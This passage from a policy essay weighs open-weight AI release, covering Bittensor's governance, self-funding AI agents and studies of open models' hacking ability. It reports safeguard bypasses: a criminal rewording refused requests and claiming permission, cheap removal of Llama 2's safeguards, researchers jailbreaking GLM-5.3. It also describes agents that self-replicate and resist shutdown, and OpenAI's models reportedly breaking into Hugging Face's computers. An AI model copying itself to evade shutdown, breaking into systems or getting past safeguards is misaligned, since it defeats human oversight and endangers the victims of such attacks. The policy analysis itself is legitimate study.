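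Making AI cheaper and more widely available does not necessarily make it safer, though. Four days after the letter, employees of the leading companies published another one, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures and described the signatories' worry as intense competitive pressure combined with AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although OpenAI had just signed the letter in favor of open weights. The two requests can be compatible, but an open model that nearly matches the leading companies' models gives those companies another reason to hurry.

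Many of the signatories also have money at stake. 吕 (2026) describes their interests in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, and in March it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models and the business around them. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power for running open models. Meta's free models make it harder for closed rivals to charge high subscription prices. Venture investors need cheap models because most startups can't afford to train their own. These investors also had slightly more influence on the first list than it appeared. Huxiu's commentary points out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, as did American Innovators Network, a lobbying group whose founding they led.

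Supporters of closed models have interests as well. The Yicai article attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's absence to their planned stock-market listings, since investors value both companies for closed models that they can charge a lot for. But OpenAI signed soon afterward, so that explanation looks too simple. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but said he had never advocated one. He added that a ban would do little against bad actors, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

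Both sides have money at stake, which is a good reason to distrust assurances from either that come without evidence. But their financial interests don't determine whether public weights help defenders, and the Hugging Face log would be the same evidence no matter who stood to profit from it.

### Power in a few hands

Many supporters of openness worry most about who will control AI if it becomes as powerful as its developers expect. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out this concern in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals that governments license the most capable models. He thought such controls could reverse the gains of the Enlightenment by returning knowledge and power to a small elite.

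Howard argued that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in itself because, like a computer or a pen, its effects depend on what people do with it. A government that wanted a guarantee of safety would therefore have to restrict who may possess the model. A few people would have full access, and everyone else could use only the products those few chose to offer. If AI is powerful enough to need such controls, the people with full access could dominate the rest, and others would try hard to join them, by theft if necessary. Howard preferred to regulate harmful applications and hold the people responsible for them liable.

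The argument has force because it gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous, but the case against openness gets stronger too. A model that can give its owner power over everyone else may also let a small group do catastrophic harm, and releasing it would give it to everyone, including the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Howard's argument holds only if the many people who would use a powerful model for protection outmatch the few who would use it to attack. Whether they would is the same unsettled question of offense and defense, with much higher stakes.

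Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter, takes the dangers more seriously than many advocates of openness do. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on the most capable systems and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

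Konwinski compares the present with the early internet, which telecom and computing companies could have turned into a closed system. Vint Cerf helped develop the rules that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Konwinski thinks the same openness would make AI safer, because medicine, aviation and engineering all improved when people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The comparison with these fields is weakest for errors that nobody can correct afterward. Investigators can study a plane crash and change the next plane, but nobody can recall a model after its release.

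Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons that would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them advanced models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its members toward methods the companies overlook. Such a commons could open the most capable models to thousands of outside researchers without letting everyone download the weights. His argument therefore supports wider access and shared control more clearly than it supports irreversible release.

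Public weights also distribute power less evenly than they seem to. Few hobbyists can run the largest open models, while a government or company with a hundred thousand processors could run many copies of one. An open model also wouldn't do much to restrain someone who had secretly built a better one. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will do this and use its model for military superiority or repression, and he thinks that whether the government also publishes weights is irrelevant to that danger. An open model that was nearly as capable would leave everyone else less helpless, which is perhaps the best reason to want one, but its developer would have to keep publishing new versions as the secret model improved.

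## The view that AI should be impossible to shut down, and the blockchain networks built on it

A developer who publishes model weights can stop publishing them, and a government can order them to stop. Some people in open communities therefore also want networks that train and run AI with no company in charge, so that nobody can shut them down.

### The case for a network with no off switch

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer who co-founded Bittensor, made the argument in FOX Business' *Ex-Google employee launches open-sourced AI protocol to challenge tech giants*. Like Jeremy Howard, he feared that a small elite would control AI, and he opposed government licenses for developing it, which he called anticompetitive. He doubted that anyone could separate ethical developers from unethical ones. He said all humans are potentially dangerous, "so we need to level the playing field". He admitted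 that a licensing law could shut down his own company, since he and his partner are known by name, but said that "Bittensor is not us". People can contribute to the network anonymously, which he thought would make it "one of the hardest things to stop".

Nous Research makes a similar case for Psyche, its network for training models jointly. *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* argues against leaving superintelligence to "a few corporations and oligarchs" and promises "censorship-resistant" training.

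The argument is reasonable if the main danger is a government or company that abuses its control. A state that can license AI developers can also refuse licenses to its critics. But a network that resists shutdown protects everyone who uses it, whatever they are building. If Yudkowsky is right about AGI, the protection against authoritarian governments would also prevent anyone from shutting down a deadly project. Nous Research calls transparent and accountable development crucial for human safety, but its announcement includes no procedure for halting a training run that looks dangerous.

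### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is closer to a marketplace than to a single AI system. Its blockchain records who holds TAO, the network's currency, and creates new TAO to pay participants. The marketplace is divided into subnets, each with its own task, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. In March 2026 there were 128 subnets, with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026). Maymin co-owns a project on the network.

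A subnet works like this:

1. Its owner defines the task and how to judge the results.
2. Miners do the task on computers they own or rent.
3. Validators test the miners and score them.
4. About every 72 minutes, the blockchain software combines the scores and pays everyone.

Miners share 41 percent of the subnet's reward, validators share 41 percent, and the owner gets 18 percent. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens committed to it. Other token holders can add their tokens to a validator's stake and receive a share of its earnings.

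Ala Shaabana, another co-founder, argues in CoinShares' *Ala Shaabana (Bittensor)* that earlier distributed computing projects failed because they had no token, so most contributors earned nothing. The token attracts contributors, but it also makes the network depend on a market. In March 2026 Bittensor was giving out about $1.2 million worth of TAO a day. This TAO was newly created rather than earned from customers, so miners could cover their electricity and rent only if other people kept buying it. The rate at which TAO is created had halved in December 2025, and more halvings are due.

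### The scoring rule, with an example

The quality of generated text is partly a matter of opinion, so a validator could give top marks to a miner it secretly owns. Bittensor counters this by ignoring high scores that lack enough support.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the exact rule. For each miner *j*, the software finds the highest score that validators holding at least a fraction κ of the stake have given or exceeded. The usual value of κ is 0.5. Call that score *C_j*. The software cuts anything above *C_j* down to it, then adds up the scores, weighted by stake:

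*R_j* = Σ *S_i* × min(*W_ij*, *C_j*)

Here *S_i* is validator *i*'s share of the stake and *W_ij* is the score that validator *i* gave miner *j*. Miners divide their pay in proportion to *R*.

In an example with three validators, A holds 50 percent of the stake, B holds 30 percent and C holds 20 percent. There are two miners, one good and one poor. An honest validator scores the good miner 0.9 and the poor one 0.1, and a dishonest validator does the reverse.

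Suppose only C cheats. Only 20 percent of the stake supports its 0.9 for the poor miner, so the software cuts it to 0.1. The poor miner's total is then 0.1. The good miner gets 0.8 × 0.9 from A and B and 0.2 × 0.1 from C, for a total of 0.74. The poor miner therefore receives 0.1 out of a combined 0.84, or about 12 percent of the pay. Without the rule, it would have received 26 percent.

| Who cheats | Stake behind the false scores | Poor miner's pay without the rule | Poor miner's pay with the rule |
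|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 26% | 12% |
| B | 30% | 34% | 13% |
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A and C | 70% | 66% | 87% |

The rule does not stop A, whose 50 percent is exactly enough to support its own false score. B and C can still protect the good miner, because they hold the other 50 percent. But if C joins A, B's honest 0.9 for the good miner lacks majority support. The software cuts it to 0.1, and the poor miner ends up with more than it would have without the rule. B can also lose part of its own reward for scoring too high.

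With slightly more stake, 51 percent, A could direct about 84 percent of the pay to the poor miner without an ally. Bittensor's developers acknowledge that their guarantees assume honest participants hold most of the stake.

A hostile majority could end a subnet's work by cutting off the pay that keeps a group of strangers working on the same project. It couldn't make a miner delete a model or turn off a computer, because it controls only money.

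### How few holders make a majority

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how the stake was divided among about 122,000 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. They work at FLock.io, which also builds decentralized AI. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

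Those percentages probably make the concentration look somewhat worse than it was. Most of the wallets belonged to miners, who do the work and don't need to hold much stake. Some subnets also had more than 10,000 wallets, far more than can take part at once, so 1 percent could mean 100 holders or more. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet.

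The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the shares, depends less on the number of tiny wallets. Its median was 0.089, the value for a subnet where about 11 holders have equal stakes and any six could outvote the rest. The number of people is harder to know, because one person may own several wallets and one validator may hold stake for many people.

Rewards were less concentrated, with a median of 24 percent going to the richest 1 percent of wallets, but they followed stake more closely than performance. For miners, the correlation with reward ranged across subnets from about 0.5 to 0.8 for stake and from 0.1 to 0.3 for performance. Performance was measured by how far validators agreed about a miner, which is only a rough guide to quality.

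Lui and Sun's data end the day before Bittensor gave each subnet its own token, so their figures may not hold today. The change gave investors more direct influence. Each subnet's token trades against TAO in an automated pool, which sets the price by keeping the product of the two token quantities constant. If someone sells enough subnet tokens to take 10 percent of the TAO out of the pool, the price falls by 19 percent, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. Bittensor has changed how it divides new TAO among subnets several times since, but its rules have favored subnets with higher token prices or more money flowing in. A large investor can therefore reduce a small subnet's rewards just by selling its tokens.

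### Who can change or pause the chain

Stake gives holders no say over the blockchain's code. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a body called the Triumvirate makes protocol changes using any two of three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which Steeves co-founded. In a roadmap, Bittensor's developers call this a "centralized model" that was useful for getting the network started.

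An earlier version of Bittensor's *Governance*, from December 2024, describes a Senate of leading validators that had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by majority vote. Developers have since removed the Senate, and as of mid-2026 token holders had no on-chain vote.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a replacement that was still in development that summer. No proposal could pass without approval from two of the three Triumvirate members. Up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners would then have one to two days to object, and the change would go ahead unless at least 51 percent voted against it.

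The foundation has also stopped the chain before. On July 2, 2024, a thief began emptying Bittensor wallets after getting malicious code into a software package that users installed. The foundation noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes later it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which halted all transactions, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*. The thief took about $8 million. Users were presumably glad that somebody could intervene, but the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop the network.

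A pause is a limited safety measure, though, because it stops scoring and payment, while the AI work happens on miners' own machines. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites an analysis by Mafrur that similarly found that AI token projects do most of their computing off the blockchain, which is used mainly for coordination and payment. Mafrur calls this an "illusion of decentralized AI". A miner with a copy of a model could keep running it through any pause. Participants who disagreed with the keyholders could also fork the blockchain, but they would have to persuade miners, investors and exchanges to accept the new currency.

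### The Covenant dispute

Covenant AI was one of Bittensor's most prominent developers. It ran three subnets and had used the network to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight language model. On April 9, 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie" in a statement that also supplied the headline of The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

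Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending its subnets' rewards, taking away its power to moderate its own chat channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and selling tokens conspicuously during disagreements. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

Steeves replied the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports his answers. He said he had no ability to suspend rewards. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running. The sales affected the subnets' rewards as any trade would, and came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described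 as honest criticism, but said Dare had remained a moderator. He said he didn't understand the claim about infrastructure, and he did not respond to the allegation that he controlled the Triumvirate.

The two accounts of the rewards are partly compatible. Under Bittensor's rules, a well-known investor can lower a subnet's rewards by selling, without using any special power, and other investors may then sell too. To the team that loses the money, this may look much like a suspension. Neither man's statement shows how much of the fall came from Steeves's own sales.

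On the evening Covenant left, Steeves wrote that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership". A version of this took effect in July. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that token holders can now lock a subnet's tokens to earn "conviction", which grows with time. Once a subnet is more than a year old and total conviction exceeds 10 percent of its tokens, ownership passes to whoever has the most conviction. The rule makes it easier to replace an owner who walks away, but it also lets wealthy investors take over a subnet from the people who built it.

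A co-founder's post became a binding rule in about three months, without an on-chain vote. That fits Dare's view of who runs Bittensor, but the keyholders may simply have liked the idea. Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive by August, according to This Week in Startups' *Can a Blockchain Actually Beat OpenAI?* (2026).

Dare said that Covenant would continue decentralized training elsewhere. The network's governance could drive the team away but couldn't make it stop building models.

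### Psyche, and the companies underneath

Psyche's participants all train the same model rather than competing for scores, so they have to stay synchronized. A coordinator program on the Solana blockchain keeps the official record of the training run's current state, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*.

LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* describes a training run divided into blocks of steps called epochs. Computers can join or leave only at the beginning or end of an epoch. At the start, each computer downloads the current model from Hugging Face or from other participants. It then trains the model and shares updates compressed heavily enough to send over ordinary internet connections. Some participants act as witnesses and check the results they receive. If too few computers or witnesses remain, the run saves its progress and pauses until more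 join.

Participants could therefore stop a run by leaving it together, but anyone who later joined or rejoined could continue it from the saved copy. How to catch people who submit false work is less settled. Another computer can repeat the training and compare results, but hardware differences and rounding errors produce small mismatches even when everyone is honest. LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, was still exploring how to tell these mismatches from cheating.

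Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the training runs as coordinated "with no human intermediary". That may be true of the record-keeping, but people at Nous Research chose what to train. They picked the datasets, and for a model called Hermes 4 they started from a 36-billion-weight model by the Chinese company ByteDance. They also planned to admit only approved computers to the test network at first, then gradually open it to everyone.

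The early computing power came from a few suppliers. For a 2024 test that used Psyche's code, Nous Research trained a 15-billion-parameter model on machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. The run continued when individual machines failed, which is useful against accidents but offers much less protection against a government that asks all five suppliers to shut their machines down.

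Bittensor also relies on conventional companies. In *Const on Building the “Monetary Computer” for AI*, from TAO Daily, a publication sympathetic to the network, Steeves explains that contributors to the 72-billion-weight model kept its weights in cloud storage. Their computers downloaded the latest version and sent back updates. A storage company could have deleted those files, although anyone with a recent copy could have uploaded it elsewhere.

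Governments could also put pressure on the network through exchanges. Miners who pay dollars to rent computers need somewhere to sell TAO. If governments forced the main exchanges to drop the currency, the blockchain would keep running, but many miners would probably leave because their pay would be hard to spend. Those who believed in the project or had another source of money might stay.

### Agents that pay their own way

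Some researchers go a step further and imagine AI agents, programs that act on their own over long periods, with no human owner to order around. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents earn cryptocurrency for their services and use it to bid for computing power. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyze how this might come about, mainly to warn about it. They distinguish four levels:

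- At level 1, a person pays for the agent's computing and can end it by closing the account.
- At level 2, the agent earns enough to pay its own bills, but it still runs in one place, and the host can shut it down.
- At level 3, it rents other computers and copies itself to them.
- At level 4, it also rewrites its own methods when platforms block it or its income dries up.

Level 2 requires expected revenue to cover the cost of running the model, renting servers, using paid tools, moving money and retrying failed work. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a running cost of roughly a dollar an hour for one model, or about $168 for a full week. The two figures come from different systems and leave out some costs, but breaking even may not require brilliant work. But on a 2025 benchmark of freelance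 projects, leading agents succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

At Level 3, the agent's lineage survives if it starts new copies faster than people take old ones down. If the copies are spread across many hosts, even a determined company can't take them down fast enough on its own.

Hardware can take control of an agent away from the person who launched it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that create their secret keys inside one, so that nobody else, including whoever deployed them, can extract the keys or spend the agents' money. The usual example is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, whose agents hold wallets and social-media accounts,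 issue tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents.

According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, "no human" can stop the Spore.fun agents. That seems too strong. Sealing a key keeps people from reading it, but whoever has the machine can still unplug it. The agents also need a company to sell them computing power. Some sellers, such as Venice.ai, accept cryptocurrency and require no account, which makes it harder to tell which customers are agents. But a court could still order the seller to close.

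Qu and colleagues judge that no fully self-sovereign agent existed as of April 2026. Most existing projects depend on one source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in a platform's policy could end that income. People can also suspend an agent's accounts or freeze funds that pass through a company. A developer who shares a wallet with the agent can empty it, and developers have a reason to keep sharing the wallet because they collect their profits through it.

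Qu and colleagues nonetheless expect central control to make such agents rarer without eliminating them. They also worry that an agent that learns from its results may discover that fraud earns more than blogging, even if its developer never intended that. They think alignment training would reduce this risk but not remove it. An agent willing to break the law might not need to earn money at all. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers without paying for access, and an agent that could do the same repeatedly would only have to copy itself faster than people could find and remove it.

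## The view that communities follow and a few developers decide

Most hobbyists, blockchain networks and self-funding agents run models that others paid to train. Nous Research built one of its Hermes models on ByteDance's weights, and rico03 could fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B only because Alibaba had trained it. Some policy researchers conclude that hobbyists and forks matter less than the few organizations able to train a strong base model. They want governments to focus on what those organizations release and on how well society can cope with it.

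The difference in cost between training a model and modifying one supports this view. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that this would have cost about $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024. Removing Llama 2's safeguards cost $200, one thirty-thousandth as much. Toh and Jain write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that a substantial share of the millions of models on public hubs are modified copies of comparatively few base releases.

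A developer's control mostly ends at release, though, so the decision to release must account for whatever people will later do with the copies. Toh and Jain would let regulators set the terms of release. Under their proposal, small models for learning would stay open, more capable ones might require registration, and nobody could download the weights of the most capable. Others on this side of the debate first want to know how much danger a given release would add.

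### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues call this quantity marginal risk, meaning the extra danger of deliberate misuse that open models create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for instance, but so can the public internet. A study that leaves out the comparison can't show how much the model contributed. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, treats one MIT study as a cautionary tale for this reason in its summary of the work.

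The assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. List the existing defenses, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of added risk: what open models let attackers do that they couldn't do before and that existing defenses don't cover.
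5. Judge how easily people could build new defenses, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The six could still be right about the danger, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased it.

### A worked case: finding software flaws

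In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for security flaws and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free attack kits such as Metasploit. Defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw wasn't enough to break in. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

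The evidence from 2026 is different. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied an attacker with little skill or money who exploits the "patch gap", the time between Mozilla publishing the code of a Firefox security fix and the update reaching users. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can work out what it repairs. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August as the successor to GLM-5.2, up to 48 hours to turn such fixes into an attack.

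GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It built a webpage that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline test environment and run preliminary trials. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending.

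How much of this is added risk depends on what attackers could already do. According to Ament and colleagues, exploiting the patch gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the most capable closed models, so few attackers could do it. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that skilled researchers could already find many of the same bugs without those models. The model seems to help an amateur much more than a government.

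Criminals also use closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission.

The safeguards on newer closed models may be harder to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so independent replication would be useful. Ament and colleagues did report that no provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked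 any of their requests.

The added risk also varies between releases. Kimi K3, which came out shortly before GLM-5.3, scored 32.2 percent in one study of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though this was the firm's best result for an open model (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

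New defenses look feasible but demanding. Every attack on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, to ship faster, and to avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but if a fix is public for a full week before users get it, an attacker who needs two days still has five left.

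The assumption that defenders would have the better tools held for only a few months. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks by itself. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 no longer looks low when it comes to amateurs attacking Firefox. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favor attackers overall, and their experiment can't settle that.

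### What the American government decided in 2024

The American government took the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had requested in October 2023. It came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from comparable closed models and from other technology. It also advised officials to ask, before restricting new weights, whether those weights would add substantially to the danger from weights already public.

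NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring because the evidence showed neither that restrictions were necessary nor that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act, possibly by restricting access, but admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

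Since 2024, the capabilities of open models have changed most. That year, NTIA thought open models might help attackers most with phishing and similar tricks in the near term. Its assessment came before an open model could break into a current browser for $1,000.

The government has also become better at measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA had asked it to track this gap, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, now does. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier. But CAISI published the assessment 22 days after the weights came out. NTIA had warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after release.

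The US government has shown that it will quickly restrict a closed model. In 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. No company could have obeyed a similar order about weights that people had already downloaded.

### Preparing for models that get out anyway

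If strong open weights are coming regardless, it may be better to focus on protection. Uren argued this in June 2026, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. He calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That means worrying less about guardrails and export bans and more about the security of government and private systems.

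*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, which leaves defenders little time. Uren also doubts that guardrails can avoid the problem Hugging Face ran into, because a model can't tell security work from crime without knowing the user's intent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the argument beyond cybersecurity. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defenses, of which aligning the models is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it "must become central". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly list society's ability to resist, recover and adapt as the last layer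 of defense, after safeguards in training, in products and in later monitoring. Users of open-weight models can remove the training safeguards and avoid the monitoring, so society has to rely more on the last layer.

Resilience work has begun to attract funding. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). OpenAI also started Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to make open-source software safer. Such work is worth doing on any of the four views, because it also protects against closed models and ordinary criminals.

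It will probably go slowly, however. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves argue that people and organizations change more slowly than AI capabilities do. They mean this partly as reassurance about how fast AI can transform society, but it also applies to hospitals and town councils. A fix can be ready in a day and still take months to reach every machine, as the Heartbleed bug showed.

Uren may also give up on withholding too soon. In the same newsletter he defends Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against criminal software, although several of its targets came back within months. He compares the work to mowing a lawn, and says it forces criminals to spend time and money rebuilding and makes them trust each other less. Delaying a dangerous model could be worthwhile for the same reason, even if a similar one eventually appears. The few months before GLM-5.3 gave defenders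 time to find those 10,000 flaws.

### What the marginal view can miss

If each of ten model releases let attackers do 20 percent more damage than the one before, none would look alarming, but together they would multiply the damage about sixfold. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so later assessments don't count the damage it added. Two developers with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model to justify a release, since whichever released second would add almost no danger. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it said that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another. A better assessment would also compare each release with what was available at a fixed date, such as 2024, and consider releases planned for the same period together.

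Small gains can also add up within a single crime. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a private AI agent could still transform it by helping a little with many tasks, from breaking in to extending access across a victim's network. An assessment of flaw-finding alone would miss most of this effect.

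A test at release also doesn't cover later versions of the model. Toh and Jain point out that a base model can pass its evaluation while its derivatives would fail, and nobody has to test those before people use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the idea of marginal risk but proposes triggers for re-evaluation. It also finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this.

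The most important objection for AGI is that some harms leave no time to adapt. Browser makers can fix a flaw after the first attack, but a pandemic could kill millions before a vaccine was ready, as Amodei argued. If an AGI escaped human control, people might never get a second chance to control it. The 2024 framework offers little help with such harms because Kapoor and colleagues designed it for deliberate misuse of known kinds, set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", and acknowledged that it can't account for unforeseen dangers.

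If only a few organizations can train a strong base model, strong open weights are inevitable only as long as at least one of them keeps choosing to publish. That may be a safe prediction, since the developers are in rival countries and have different reasons to release. But it depends on perhaps a dozen decisions, and governments might be able to change some of them.

### The questions in dispute

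The four views rest partly on different values, such as how much someone fears tyranny compared with extinction. They also depend on factual questions that evidence could help answer:

- **Can open communities advance the frontier?** Yudkowsky's "eager open-source collaborative" has to be able to build AGI, or at least finish someone else's. If communities mainly spread what companies publish, the companies' decisions matter more.
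- **Could volunteers pool enough computing power to train a near-AGI model?** Without it, a network that nobody can shut down would still depend on a company for its next base model.
- **How well do safeguards survive modification?** Durable safeguards would make a release less dangerous. If anyone can remove them cheaply, an assessment has to assume that someone will.
- **Do open communities restrain themselves once harm is obvious?** Their response to sexual deepfakes is a test, because the harm is already happening and the victims are real people.
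- **Does openness produce enough safety research and defensive tools to outweigh the help it gives attackers?** The answer may be yes for software and no for biology.
- **When a developer or maintainer stops, does the work stop?** The right to fork suggests that others will carry on, but they may lack the money, data or interest.
- **Can hubs, chip suppliers or governments stop a model's spread?** Aguirre's plan for enforceable limits needs them to succeed at least before release, while Uren expects them to fail.

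## Whether open communities advance the frontier or mainly spread it

People who claim that "open source" is catching up with the leading companies may be referring to very different groups. Companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot train large models and publish the weights. Researchers inside and outside companies publish methods that anyone can use. Volunteers compress, fine-tune and merge models that others have trained.

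Z.ai is a large company that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July its market value was about $65 billion, according to CAISI. When its GLM models come close to Anthropic's, one large company is catching up with another, possibly without any help from volunteers. Z.ai could also keep its next model private, although methods that have already been published can't be withdrawn.

### How far open-weight models trail

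Researchers usually estimate the gap between open and closed models by finding the first closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model on the same test, and measuring the time between the two releases.

Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

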